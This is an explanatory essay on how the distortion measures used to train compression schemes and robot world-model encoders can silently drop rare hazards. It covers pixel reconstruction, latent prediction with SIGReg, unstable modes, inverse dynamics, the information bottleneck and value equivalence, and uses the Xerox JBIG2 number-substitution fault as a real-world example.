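Suppose a warehouse system correctly identifies 80 percent of people and 80 percent of pallets. It mistakes each for the other 18 percent of the time and labels each "empty" 2 percent of the time. It recognizes 96 percent of empty aisles and labels the rest "person" or "pallet" equally often. Then $\lambda d$ is 1.5 for person and pallet and 3.8 for person and empty aisle. The unknown $\lambda$ cancels in the ratio, so if the system is efficient, it behaves as though confusing a person with an empty aisle were only about two and a half times as bad as confusing a person with a pallet.

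This shortcut is too crude for hazards because it averages the penalty for a miss with the penalty for a false alarm. Sims uses Bayesian inference to estimate a whole table of penalties, in which each direction of error can have its own value. The resulting model closely matched people's confusions in nine published experiments on subjects including taste, musical timbre and line length. A good match is weak evidence by itself, since a flexible enough table can account for almost any pattern of errors.

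A better test is to change the penalties for errors and check whether the inferred penalties change to match. In one of the experiments that Sims reanalysed, people identified tones of different loudness for points that they could exchange for money. One condition penalized all errors symmetrically, and the other penalized overestimates more than underestimates. The inferred penalties were symmetric in the first condition and clearly asymmetric in the second. Sims also applied the approach to the JPEG image format, whose priorities can be read from its algorithm. JPEG preserves gradual changes across an image more accurately than fine detail, and its errors followed the predicted exponential pattern. An earlier paper, *The cost of misremembering* (Sims, 2015), uses similar reasoning to estimate the loss function implicit in people's visual memory.

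In *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) have since applied the method to artificial systems. They inferred distortion measures for people and 18 image-recognition models from the way they confused 16 categories of object in blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded pictures, then computed the rate-distortion curve that each measure implies. CLIP, a model that learned from images and their captions, was about as accurate as people, but its curve was steeper and its slope varied more. Two systems with similar accuracy can therefore have different trade-offs between rate and distortion.

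It is less clear how much this reveals about a latent. Caglar and colleagues compared the inferred costs with distances between categories inside the networks. Just before the output layer, the median correlation was only 0.08, although it was positive for every model they checked. Rare hazards make the costs even harder to estimate. An engineer would need about 100,000 ordinary frames to see 100 examples of a one-in-1,000 hazard, and if the system missed 2 percent of them, there would be only two errors from which to estimate the cost.

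### Why the specification stays hidden

Designers often adopt Hamming error or squared error with a line of code instead of deliberately choosing a distortion measure. These defaults still express a value judgment, even though they look neutral, because leaving out weights is the same as weighting every symbol or sample equally.

Even carefully chosen distortion measures were often chosen for a different purpose. Bates, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive allocation of human visual working memory capacity*, point out that the designers of the MP3 audio format used knowledge of which errors human listeners tolerate or mind less. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, describes such compression as "opinionated about the receiver" and gives the example of a dog whistle, from which MP3 would probably discard the only information in the signal. JPEG likewise suits human viewers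 by preserving gradual changes better than fine detail, but a thin cable in front of a drone is fine detail. The designers of these formats were experts in sound and image quality and had no reason to consider robot collisions.

Testing may not expose the problem, because the usual test score is an average, often the same one that training minimized. If Kulkarni and colleagues had ranked their two drone encoders by error over the whole image, they would have picked the one that loses branches. Rudner and Toner consider specification problems more worrying for people who decide where to use machine learning when those problems do not show up in test settings.

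### The Xerox scanner fault

In a well-documented failure of this kind, which involved no robot or neural network, a Xerox office machine changed numbers in scanned documents. The German computer scientist David Kriesel discovered the problem on 24 July 2013. Kriesel explains in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that he had scanned a construction plan that gave the floor area of each room. In the scan, one large room was labelled as about 14 square metres, while a much smaller room next to it was labelled as about 22. According to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*, a figure of 21.11 had become 14.13. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85, which someone noticed only because the numbers were supposed to be in ascending order.

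Kriesel had switched off character recognition, so the machines stored the scans only as images, in a format for scanned text called JBIG2. A JBIG2 encoder can cut the page into small patches, group patches that look alike, and save one representative of each group to use in place of every patch in it. If a 6 falls into a group whose representative is an 8, the copy shows a sharp, well-formed 8. A lossless version of the technique also saves the differences between each patch and its representative, which corrects such mistakes. Xerox seems to have left out that step, though Kriesel could not inspect the source code.

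Grouping patches by similarity implies a distortion measure that counts any difference below the matching threshold as zero. The difference between a 6 and an 8 in small type can fall below that threshold, because it is one short stroke. For someone reading an invoice, that stroke matters more than anything else in the patch. The reader would have known to doubt a blurred digit, but the substituted digit looked clean.

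How far this was a choice of values depends on the scanner's quality setting. In the "normal" setting, the substitutions were a known consequence of the design. Xerox executives told Kriesel on 6 August that the company knew about them, and he described the setting as deliberately neglecting data integrity to produce small files. A warning beside the setting said that image quality was "generally acceptable" but that "character substitution errors may occur with some originals". Xerox had therefore disclosed the trade-off, but users saw this warning only if they opened the settings page, the other warnings were in a manual of about 300 pages, and the support staff Kriesel first contacted had never heard of the problem.

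Xerox's *Update on Scanning Issue* told customers that they would not see substitutions with the factory defaults, which used the "higher" setting. Kriesel then reproduced the fault at that setting, and later at the highest one. On 12 August, Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old software bug. TechCentral.ie's *Impact of Xerox character-substitution bug wider than thought* quotes the company's corrected position, that the better settings made substitutions much less likely on difficult documents but did not eliminate them. At these settings, the revealed specification included substitutions that the design specification ruled out, so only the "normal" setting is an example of a measure that worked as designed and still failed its users.

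The fault affected models with hundreds of thousands of units in use. Kriesel warned of wrong medicine doses and unsafe bridges but documented no injuries. Xerox's patch removed the pattern matching altogether.

### Objections

One objection, which is partly right, is that the values lie in the planner's objective, because the planner chooses the actions and the distortion measure does not. In the example where the code merges a person with an empty aisle, suppose that the penalty is 1 for stopping and 100 for hitting a person. One in six frames with the "empty" latent contains a person, so driving on has an expected penalty of about 17. A planner given these figures stops whenever it receives that latent. Nobody is hurt, but the robot stands still in 60 percent of all frames, and five out of six of those stops are unnecessary.

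If a person appears in only 1 frame in 1,000 and the aisle is still empty half the time, the expected cost of driving on falls to about 0.2, so the same planner drives and sometimes hits someone. Its objective is no worse than before. With a latent that detected people, it would stop for them and drive through empty aisles, but this encoder makes that policy impossible. Raising the cost of a collision to 1,000 would only make the planner stop at every empty aisle again. So a distortion measure doesn't determine behaviour on its own, but it limits which trade-offs between collisions and delays the planner can reach.

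Robots are far from having enough capacity to encode their inputs without loss. This answers a second objection, that the choice of measure is unimportant when nothing is lost. Even at one byte per distance, the drone's depth image contains about a million bits, while 128 numbers stored at 32 bits each hold about 4,000. Lossless compression would have to shrink the image roughly 250-fold to fit it into those numbers.

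Designers also have a reason to leave distinctions out, because encoding more of them generally takes more bits. Marzen and DeDeo studied simulated environments with many equally likely states and randomly drawn penalties for confusing one state with another. If an organism could tolerate an average penalty above the smallest penalty for any mistake, the rate it needed levelled off as the number of states grew. Below that tolerance, the rate kept growing with the logarithm of the number of states. Real environments are more structured than this, but the result suggests why a designer with limited bits would stop well short of an exact description. Even an encoder with spare capacity may not use it to represent the hazard, as the maze with 192 latent numbers showed.

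The last objection is that later training can repair the loss, and Conklin gives a reason to take it seriously. A language model first learns to predict the next word, and that objective determines which information is worth keeping. When developers then train it to produce responses that people prefer, what counts as distortion changes, and the model's internal representations reorganize around the new goal. Developers could retrain a robot's encoder in the same way, replacing pixel error with a collision penalty.

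Retraining works if it changes the encoder and uses original observations that contain the hazard. But the developers have then repaired the loss by writing a new measure, which supports the view that the measure was the problem. If they freeze the encoder and train only the planner, the planner still receives the same latent whether the aisle is empty or has a person in it. Retraining also cannot restore what was lost from observations that survive only in compressed form. Xerox's patch fixed future scans, but if an owner had thrown away the paper, nobody could prove from the old file whether a digit had been a 6 or an 8.

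## What image reconstruction and latent prediction leave out

Engineers often train a world model's encoder before anyone has chosen the robot's task. The training signal then has to come from the recordings themselves, rather than from a collision penalty or a score for delivered parcels. Designers usually minimize either the error in the decoder's copy of the image (reconstruction) or the error in the predicted next latent (latent prediction). Reconstruction tends to omit small or faint hazards. Latent prediction can omit a hazard of any size, because its loss may be the same whether or not the latent contains the hazard.

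### Why pixel error favours large, high-contrast areas

Squared error adds up over pixels, as in the earlier trade-off between the branch and the wall. Leaving out an object that covers $n$ pixels, each differing from the background by $c$, therefore adds $nc^2$ to the error. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the mortar lines of a brick wall might cover 1,000 pixels with a contrast of 0.2, so leaving them out adds 40. Leaving out a grey cable that covers 60 pixels with a contrast of 0.1 adds 0.6. The bricks also take few bits, because the pattern repeats and the encoder has to store little more than its size, angle and starting point. An encoder with a limited rate will therefore usually keep the bricks before the cable.

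In an early example, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained variational autoencoders, the same type of network as the drone's, on images from video games. The Doom encoder reproduced unimportant details of the brick patterns on the side walls, while the Car Racing encoder failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered for the task. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that an encoder trained without a task has no information about what will be useful. They suggested training the encoder together with a model that predicts rewards, but noted that it might then need retraining for each new task.

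Encoders have improved a great deal since 2018, but squared error still gives every pixel equal weight. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that a system's state has only a few degrees of freedom, while its image has tens of thousands of pixels, most of them background that the controller ignores. Using capacity to encode the background makes the few important regions less accurate, so the paper's loss gives those regions more weight.

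Squared error causes another problem when the decoder must produce a future image. The prediction with the lowest expected error is the average of the possible futures, and *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) calls the resulting blur a long-standing fault of predictors trained on pixels. Suppose a person behind a shelf will step into the aisle with probability $p$. The lowest-error prediction shows the person at $p$ times full contrast. At $p = 0.5$ the figure is faintly visible, but at $p = 0.01$ the aisle looks empty. At that probability, learning to include the figure lowers the expected training error by only $p^2nc^2$, a ten-thousandth of what a fully visible person would contribute.

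### Accurate predictions and poor control

An average prediction score can also be a poor guide to a robot's performance, even without an encoder. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) studies models that predict a system's next physical state from its current state and an action. Training maximizes the probability the model assigns to recorded transitions, while the planner that uses the model maximizes reward. The paper uses the term **objective mismatch** for optimizing one objective in the hope that another will also improve.

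The team trained 1,000 models for CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. Models that assigned a higher likelihood to recordings of expert behaviour tended to earn more reward. There was no clear trend between reward and likelihood on data that covered the full range of states.

They then took a CartPole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly, so anyone choosing between the two models by likelihood would have picked the worse one. The two models led to similar plans except at one moment, when a small difference in the prediction changed the action. Ordinary training doesn't search for bad models like this, so the result doesn't estimate how often they occur.

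As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to prediction errors near an expert's path. This helped when there was little training data, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Performance got worse when all the training data lay very close to that path, because the model hadn't learned what happens away from it, which is often where the hazards for a robot are.

### Perceptual and adversarial losses

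Few designers of modern image encoders rely on squared error alone. *Generative modelling in latent space* (Dieleman, 2025) describes the usual training setup for encoders used in image generation, which adds two more losses. A **perceptual loss** passes the original and the reconstruction through a separate, pretrained network and penalizes differences between the features it extracts. An **adversarial loss** trains the autoencoder to produce reconstructions that another network classifies as real images, while that network is trained to tell the two apart.

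Some world models borrow part of this recipe. *Latent Particle World Models* (2026) uses plain squared error for simulated scenes, but for real ones it uses

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + 0.1\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(\hat{x})\|^2$$

where $\phi$ extracts features with VGG, an image-recognition network. The perceptual term preserves sharp detail that squared error largely ignores, so it may well protect a thin cable better. But the network behind $\phi$ learned its features for a different purpose. If it responds weakly to cables, so does the added term.

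The adversarial term rewards realism, even when the result departs further from the original. In Dieleman's example of a dog in a field, the original and the reconstruction often look identical side by side, but flipping between them reveals many differences in the grass. This is useful for image generation because viewers care that there is grass, not where each blade is, so the latent can be much smaller. But a tripwire in the grass is about as thin as a blade. A reconstruction without the wire would look clean, as the Xerox copies did, and could pass the adversarial network as easily as one with it. That leaves only the other two terms to preserve the wire.

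### Why latent prediction has no fixed target

If $E$ is the encoder and $P$ the predictor, the loss for latent prediction is

$$\|P(E(o_t),\,a_t) - E(o_{t+1})\|^2$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. A reconstruction has to match an image that training cannot change. Here the target, $E(o_{t+1})$, comes from the same encoder that is learning. If the encoder gives two scenes the same latent, predicting one when the other occurs costs nothing. The implicit distortion between two scenes is therefore the distance between their latents, and training can reduce the loss by shrinking that distance as well as by predicting better. An encoder that gives every image the same latent has no prediction error at all.

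Designers add a method to prevent this collapse. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) combines the prediction loss with a penalty called SIGReg. SIGReg projects a batch of latents onto 1,024 random directions and compares the values along each direction with a standard bell curve, so a constant latent would receive a large penalty. Other systems penalize correlations among the latent's numbers and low variance in them, or compute the target with a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

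Variance and correlation penalties require latents to vary, but don't specify which features of the world they should vary with. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) proves that, under such a penalty, no constant encoder is optimal if another encoder can reach a low enough loss. It also warns that a latent that hasn't collapsed can still be insensitive to differences that matter for the task.

A simple case shows what this objective favours. Suppose the latent has room for two numbers, and the penalty requires them to be uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Because the encoder must rescale whatever it keeps, a component's original variance no longer matters. If a component has a correlation of $\rho$ with its own value in the next frame, keeping it adds $1-\rho^2$ to the prediction error. The drone's three components from the earlier example might then compare as follows:

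| Component | Variance | Correlation with next frame | Reconstruction error if dropped | Prediction error if kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the scene | 16 | 0.9 | 16 | 0.19 |
| Slope of the ground | 4 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Position of the cable | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Reconstruction drops the cable because it has the smallest variance. Latent prediction keeps the cable and drops the slope, which is the hardest to predict. If gusts of wind tossed the cable about and its correlation between consecutive frames fell to 0.3, keeping it would add 0.91 to the prediction error, and latent prediction would drop the cable instead. For the same reason, latent prediction is more likely to keep hazards that stay in view. A signal that marks a rare hazard has a correlation of about 0.99 if the hazard lasts 100 frames on average, and close to zero if it lasts one.

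This calculation assumes independent, normally distributed components, a linear encoder and no influence from the robot's actions. Trained networks can behave differently. In the maze that Mootz and colleagues studied, the block was presumably very predictable, yet the latent almost entirely omitted it, possibly because a nonlinear encoder can produce many varied numbers from the ball's position alone and so meet the variety requirement without encoding the block.

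LeWorldModel shows that latent prediction can also preserve a lot of information. In a task where an agent pushes a block, Maes and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to estimate physical quantities from the latent. The estimates correlated at 0.999 with the block's true position and 0.990 with its angle. In a robot-arm task, they trained a decoder, after the model itself was trained, to turn predicted latents into pictures. The pictures kept the overall layout but lost some finer details, such as the angle of the tool at the end of the arm.

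The researchers also changed recordings partway through and measured how much the prediction error rose. The rise was statistically significant when an object jumped to a random place, but smaller and not significant when an object changed colour. Insensitivity to colour is useful for pushing blocks, but dangerous if the robot has to notice a warning light.

Engineers cannot tell from the training loss which of these outcomes has occurred. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) makes this argument about collapse in general and tests for it with probes on held-out data. Engineers can probe for a hazard in the same way, but only if they have thought of it and labelled it.

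### The case for discarding unpredictable detail

Much of what a camera records, such as moving leaves, ripples on water and sensor noise, is unpredictable and useless. In the example above, reconstruction would first keep a patch of flickering light with a variance of 100 and no correlation between frames, while latent prediction would drop that patch first. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) tested this in a small simulated system with a strong random distractor. The distractor overwhelmed the representations of models trained to reconstruct observations, but latent prediction filtered it out.

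*Contrastive World Models* (2026) uses a related method that has no pixel decoder and trains latents to share as much information as possible with features of future images. In small-scale experiments, it matched Dreamer, a well-known world model trained by reconstruction, in ordinary scenes and did substantially better in scenes with distractors or video backgrounds. A robot whose encoder uses bits to represent distractors such as leaves may be less safe than one whose encoder ignores them.

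Latent prediction has also proved useful outside robotics. *Equilibrium World Models* (Schaab and Scheidegger, 2026) used it to compress the distribution of wealth in a simulated economy at least 25-fold. With the same computing budget, the learned summary captured the features that mattered for households' decisions better than either the full histogram or the statistics economists usually choose by hand. But Schaab and Scheidegger could check the resulting decisions against exact equations for the full distribution, and a warehouse robot has no such equations for its surroundings.

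There is also a case for keeping a fixed target. Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, argue that the loss should be generative and grounded in observation data. Under such a loss, missing any hazard visible in the training images adds to the loss, if only slightly. *StarWM* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off, in which reconstruction overemphasizes irrelevant detail and methods without it can lose key information. In an example of the second problem from *Frozen Flows Forget*, a model retrained on latents alone predicted 64 steps of a robot moving an object. The object disappeared from steps 28 to 40, in the middle of the move, and reappeared only in the basket.

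Unpredictable things can also be relevant. The moment when a person steps out from behind a shelf is hard to predict, and an encoder can lower its prediction error by responding weakly to it. If the person stays in view, encoding them starts to lower the prediction error, but by then the robot has less time to stop.

### Unstable modes

A hazard can disappear from an encoder's representation even when it is perfectly predictable. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for systems with **unstable modes**, which are patterns of motion that grow unless a controller corrects them. For example, when a robot balances a pole upright, a slight lean grows until the pole falls, unless the robot corrects it.

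The proofs concern linear systems, in which the next state is $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Ba_t$. The matrix $A$ describes what happens without intervention, and $B$ describes the effect of the action $a_t$. A linear encoder turns the state into a latent through a matrix $F$, apart from a constant shift. Lemma 1 states that a controller that receives only latents can stabilize the system if and only if there is no nonzero direction $v$ with

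$$Av = \lambda v, \qquad Fv = 0, \qquad |\lambda| \ge 1$$

In other words, every pattern that doesn't die away by itself must show up in the latent. The lemma assumes that a controller with full information could stabilize the system, and that the original observations reveal its state.

Two runs whose starting states differ by $v$ show why the condition is necessary. Their starting latents are the same, so the controller takes the same action in both. After one step the states differ by $\lambda v$, which also leaves the latent unchanged, so the next action is the same too. After $t$ steps the states differ by $\lambda^t v$. This difference never shrinks, so the controller cannot bring both runs to rest.

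Lemma 2 states that, for some unstable systems and some training data, an encoder that discards every unstable mode can minimize both the prediction loss and SIGReg. Suppose a robot has a lean $u$ that grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and a vibration $s$ that halves:

$$u_{t+1} = 1.2\,u_t + a_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = 0.5\,s_t + a_t$$

Let the latent be $s$ alone, rescaled to a variance of 1. The next value of $s$ depends only on its present value and the action, so the predictor can predict it exactly. If $s$ is normally distributed in the training data, SIGReg is also at its minimum. This encoder then has the lowest possible loss, even though runs with very different leans produce the same latents. If nobody intervenes, a lean of 0.01 grows to 0.38 in 20 steps, while the latent settles to zero.

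The lemma doesn't imply that training will find such an encoder. If $u$ also followed a bell curve, an encoder that kept only $u$ would have the same loss. Toso and colleagues therefore trained encoders on a similar two-variable system, with growth factors of 1.25 and 0.85 and a latent of one number. The starting states varied 30 times as much along the stable mode as along the unstable one. They defend this as realistic, because data collected under a policy that avoids catastrophes rarely include large movements in a dangerous direction. The trained model represented the unstable direction badly, and the controller built on it failed. When they replaced the factor of 1.25 with 0.25, so that both modes died away on their own, standard training caused no such problem.

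### Misweighted and silent measures

A distortion measure **misweights** a hazard if omitting the hazard raises the loss by less than it should. Pixel error misweights the grey cable, because erasing it raises the loss by only 0.6, even though a collision might destroy a drone. A measure is **silent** about a hazard if the lowest achievable loss is the same whether or not the encoder keeps it. In the two-variable example, latent prediction with SIGReg is silent about the lean.

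If a measure misweights a hazard, a higher rate can eventually make the encoder keep it, as happened with the cable once the encoder had more than 5 bits. Changing the balance between rate and distortion can do the same. Neither change is guaranteed to help if the measure gives the hazard no weight at all. The encoder that keeps only the vibration minimizes both terms of the loss separately, so it remains optimal whatever weight the designer gives to SIGReg. A larger latent would have room for the lean, but leaving it out still wouldn't increase the loss.

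The two faults also call for different checks. An engineer can erase a cable from a test image, compute how much the pixel error rises, and decide whether that penalty is too small. If the measure sets no penalty for losing a hazard, the engineer has to probe the latent instead. A good result from one training run may not carry over to the next, because an encoder can keep information about a hazard for reasons unrelated to the loss. LeWorldModel may have kept the block's angle partly for such reasons.

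Gaps in a distortion measure can come from the training data as well as from the formula. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AVL-JEPA* that latent prediction doesn't require an encoder to distinguish two scenes if the same predictions hold in both for every action in the training data. If a warehouse robot's recordings never show it driving off a loading dock, the loss may not require the latent to distinguish the edge of the dock from a painted line. Pixel error would penalize drawing the wrong one, but only if the training images include a dock.

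Qiao and colleagues also explain why anti-collapse penalties don't prevent this problem. The penalties depend on the overall distribution of latents, not on which action produced each change. As long as the images are varied, latents can satisfy the penalties without containing any information about the effects of actions.

### Inferring the robot's actions

Toso and colleagues' remedy is to add an **inverse dynamics** term to the loss. Another network receives the latents from the start and end of a short recording and is trained to predict the robot's actions in between. In the two-variable example, the final vibration after two steps is $0.25\,s_0 + 0.5\,a_0 + a_1$, so a latent that contains only $s$ gives one equation for two unknown actions. If the latent also contains $u$, the final lean, $1.44\,u_0 + 1.2\,a_0 + a_1$, gives a second equation, and the actions can be recovered.

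The general theorem is that if the network recovers the actions exactly, and the actions in the data are varied enough, the encoder cannot have discarded any direction the actions can reach within the recording. A second theorem shows why longer recordings favour unstable modes. The effect of an early action grows along those modes and fades along the others, so they eventually dominate the visible response to the actions.

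In simulation, Toso and colleagues tested the remedy on CartPole with a standard controller that uses a linear approximation of the world model near the upright position. The controller succeeded in none of ten trials with latent prediction and SIGReg, and in all ten with inverse dynamics. On a simulated two-legged walker, the average distance covered rose from under 0.7 metres to 9.15 metres, compared with 14.43 metres for a planner that used the true simulator.

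The CartPole failure doesn't show that the SIGReg encoder lost the pole's lean. Two planners that search through action sequences succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of trials with the same kind of latent, so the encoder must have kept enough information for them. Besides the images, the encoder received the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed as numbers. When the team removed these numbers from models built on a pretrained image encoder, success fell to zero for every planner they tried.

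The theorem also covers only what the robot's actions can affect. A pedestrian across the street moves regardless of what the robot does, so information about the pedestrian doesn't help to infer the robot's actions. Information about a fixed cable helps only if the recordings include collisions with it. *StarWM*, which also uses inverse dynamics, reports weak guidance for passively moving objects and some static targets. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) replaces the Gaussian penalty with a task of identifying the action. By its own account, this forces the encoder to keep exactly the information that distinguishes the effects of actions. Many hazards fall outside what this measure protects.

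Adding the inverse dynamics term after the encoder is fixed may not work. Toso and colleagues applied it to a small trainable layer on top of two frozen image encoders, iBOT and DINOv2. With the linear controller, the best version based on iBOT balanced the pole in every trial, but no version based on DINOv2 succeeded. They conclude that inverse dynamics can reshape the information a frozen encoder has kept but cannot recover what it has discarded.

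Qiao and colleagues keep SIGReg, add an inverse-dynamics term, and then train the model to make the same predictions from clean and slightly noisy images. On a block-pushing task with noisy camera images, their model succeeded 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 15.3 percent for LeWorldModel. This is good evidence that the new latents serve the task better, but none of the four tasks tested whether they preserve information about hazards.

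### Irreversible steps

A planner can choose a dangerous action even when the latent encodes the hazard. Many planners choose the action whose predicted latent is closest to the goal's latent, but neither latent prediction nor SIGReg requires distances between latents to reflect danger. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (Hu, 2026) gives the example of a cup that can slide or tip over, two outcomes that may look alike even though only the slide can be undone.

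Hu replaces the encoder's whole objective with one based on a directed distance:

$$d(x \to y) = \sum_i \max(0,\ y_i - x_i)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are latents, and only the coordinates that increase from $x$ to $y$ count, so the distance from $x$ to $y$ can differ from the distance from $y$ to $x$. During training, the encoder receives a state and a batch of candidates and must identify the one that came later in the same recording. In the data, cups tip over but are never set upright again. Training therefore makes the distance from tipped to upright large, without any labels for danger.

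Hu compared this objective with LeWorldModel's and two others on picking out irreversible steps in four simulated environments, keeping the network design, data and number of training updates the same. Hu measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen irreversible step gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen reversible one. Guessing gives 0.5. The directed distance scored between 0.95 and 1.00, and LeWorldModel between 0.39 and 0.59.

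The danger score for LeWorldModel was the length of the step in latent space, so a low AUC doesn't mean that its latent had lost the information about danger. When the goal was three steps away and the planner searched every sequence of actions, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96 to 100 percent of trials. But when the agent looked only one step ahead and the direct route to the goal crossed a cliff, it reached none of the goals with LeWorldModel and fell in 64 percent of runs. With the directed distance, it reached 87 percent of these goals and never fell.

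Better prediction would probably not have fixed this. In a separate test with goals up to 40 steps away, Hu replaced the learned predictor with the true physics of the environment. Planning with LeWorldModel's distances still failed in 42 percent of cliff trials at the longest range, so the distances caused these failures.

These test environments are tiny. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, the cliff world is a grid of 6 by 6 squares, and each environment has five actions and one kind of irreversible event. The training data came from random actions and included many accidents, which few companies would allow a real robot to have. In the pendulum environment, 22 percent of the trials with the most distant goals ended in a fall even with the directed distance. Irreversibility is also an imperfect stand-in for harm. Sealing a parcel is hard to undo but harmless, while a robot that hits someone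 does harm but can usually move back to where it started.

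## Encoders that keep only what predicts a chosen target

Pixel error favours features that are large and high in contrast, and latent prediction favours features that are easy to predict. Neither property makes a feature useful. In a third approach, the designer names a target, such as whether a manoeuvre ends in a collision, and trains the encoder to keep only what helps to predict it. A cable one pixel wide can then matter more than the whole wall behind it. But this training doesn't reward the encoder for keeping a hazard that doesn't affect the target.

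### The information bottleneck

In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) argued that rate-distortion theory is incomplete because the designer must supply the distortion measure, and an arbitrary measure amounts to an arbitrary selection of features. They thought the correct measure for speech was virtually impossible to write down, because nobody knows exactly which components of the sound a listener's brain uses. It is often easier to name a second variable that the signal should predict, which for a speech recording might be the transcript or the speaker's identity.

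If $X$ is the observation, $Z$ the latent and $Y$ the target, the encoder minimizes

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

The first term is the rate. The second is the number of bits the latent carries about the target, multiplied by a factor $\beta$ that sets how much rate each of those bits is worth.

No distortion measure appears in this objective, but it implies one. The encoder computes the latent from the observation alone, so the latent cannot carry more information about the target than the observation does. The amount lost is

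$$I(X;Y) - I(Z;Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid z)\big)\big]$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the best forecast of the target from the observation, and $p(y\mid z)$ is the best from the latent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, measures how far the second forecast departs from the first, and is zero only if they agree. Since $I(X;Y)$ doesn't depend on the encoder, minimizing the objective is the same as minimizing the rate plus $\beta$ times the expected divergence. The divergence is therefore the distortion measure, and the choice of target determines it. Unlike squared error, it depends on the encoder through $p(y\mid z)$, so Tishby and colleagues solve for the encoder and $p(y\mid z)$ together.

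In the earlier warehouse robot example, the latent has one bit, and the aisle is empty in 50 percent of frames and contains a pallet in 20 percent, a trolley in 20 percent and a person in 10 percent. Now the target is whether the parcel arrives late. This happens 90 percent of the time if a pallet or trolley blocks the aisle, and 10 percent of the time otherwise, because people step aside. Grouping the person with the empty aisle loses no information about lateness, while grouping the person with the pallet and the trolley loses 0.18 bits per frame. The two codes have the same Hamming error, but an encoder that keeps the most information about lateness will use the more dangerous one, which does not distinguish a person from an empty aisle.

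If the target is whether a person is in the aisle, the best code keeps only that information, so the robot can't tell a pallet from an empty aisle.

With the right target, the information bottleneck preserves rare hazards better than Hamming error does. If the target is the presence of a hazard, an ideal encoder keeps that information for any $\beta$ above 1, however rare the hazard is, because each bit used to encode it gives a full bit about the target. Hazards that seldom cause harm are harder to preserve. If the target is an accident, and its only cause is a rare hazard that leads to an accident in 1 of 100 encounters, $\beta$ has to exceed about 100 for the encoder to keep the hazard. Tishby and colleagues also assume that the joint statistics of $X$ and $Y$ are known, while a robot's designers must estimate them from recordings that contain few accidents.

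### Compression for machine vision

Engineers already apply this idea to images that only software will analyse, and the groups behind the JPEG and MPEG formats are working on standards for it. *Rate-Accuracy Bounds in Visual Coding for Machines* (Bajić, 2025) illustrates it with a picture of a road. If the task is to count vehicles, a roadside tree is irrelevant, and removing its branches saves bits. The tree would be relevant to a driver if it were about to fall.

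*Learned Multimodal Compression for Autonomous Driving* (Hadizadeh and Bajić, 2024) passes sets of six camera images and one laser scan through the first layers of a network trained to detect objects, then compresses the resulting features. Each set shrank from about 52 megabytes to 21 kilobytes, almost 2,500 to 1, with no loss in the detection score.

They reason that if a network discards information at each layer and still detects objects well, the discarded information must have been irrelevant to detection. This is roughly right for the labelled categories, but a detector with no category for fallen branches can get a perfect score from features that contain no information about them.

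Bajić also calculated that, in principle, about 150 bits per picture would be enough for perfect accuracy in a simplified version of object detection, with up to 15 objects per picture, 98 possible positions and 80 categories. Current methods use roughly a thousand times as many. Bajić sees this gap as room for improvement, but it may also be an accidental safety margin. Today's compressed features carry much information that their task doesn't require, possibly including information about hazards nobody labelled, and engineers will remove more of it as they approach the theoretical minimum.

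### Value equivalence

For a robot that plans, the obvious target is reward. A state's **value** is the total future reward that a robot can expect from it under a given policy, or rule for choosing actions. Many planners compute values by repeating one calculation, the Bellman update:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

Here $v$ is the current estimate of the values, $\pi$ is the policy that picks action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards.

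Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two world models **value equivalent**, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions $v$, if they give the same Bellman updates for every pairing of a policy with a function. A planner that uses only those policies and functions works equally well with either model. If the sets include all possible policies and functions, only the true model is value equivalent to the environment. Smaller sets allow simpler models, which can disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task (*Proper Value Equivalence*, 2021).

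This is a remedy for objective mismatch, the problem Lambert and colleagues found in models trained for accurate prediction. In simulated tasks such as navigating four rooms and balancing a pole, Grimm and colleagues found that value-equivalent models generally led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models had little capacity. They argue that the same principle underlies MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program.

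Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, turned the definition into a distortion measure. The distortion between the true model $M$ and a simpler model $\hat{M}$ is the largest squared difference between their updates:

$$d(M,\hat{M}) = \sup_{\pi,\,v,\,s}\big(\mathcal{T}^{M}_\pi v(s) - \mathcal{T}^{\hat{M}}_\pi v(s)\big)^2$$

The supremum covers every state, so a hazard that affects the reward counts in full even if the robot rarely meets it. Training usually weakens this protection, because engineers estimate the difference from recorded transitions, which include few or none from rare states.

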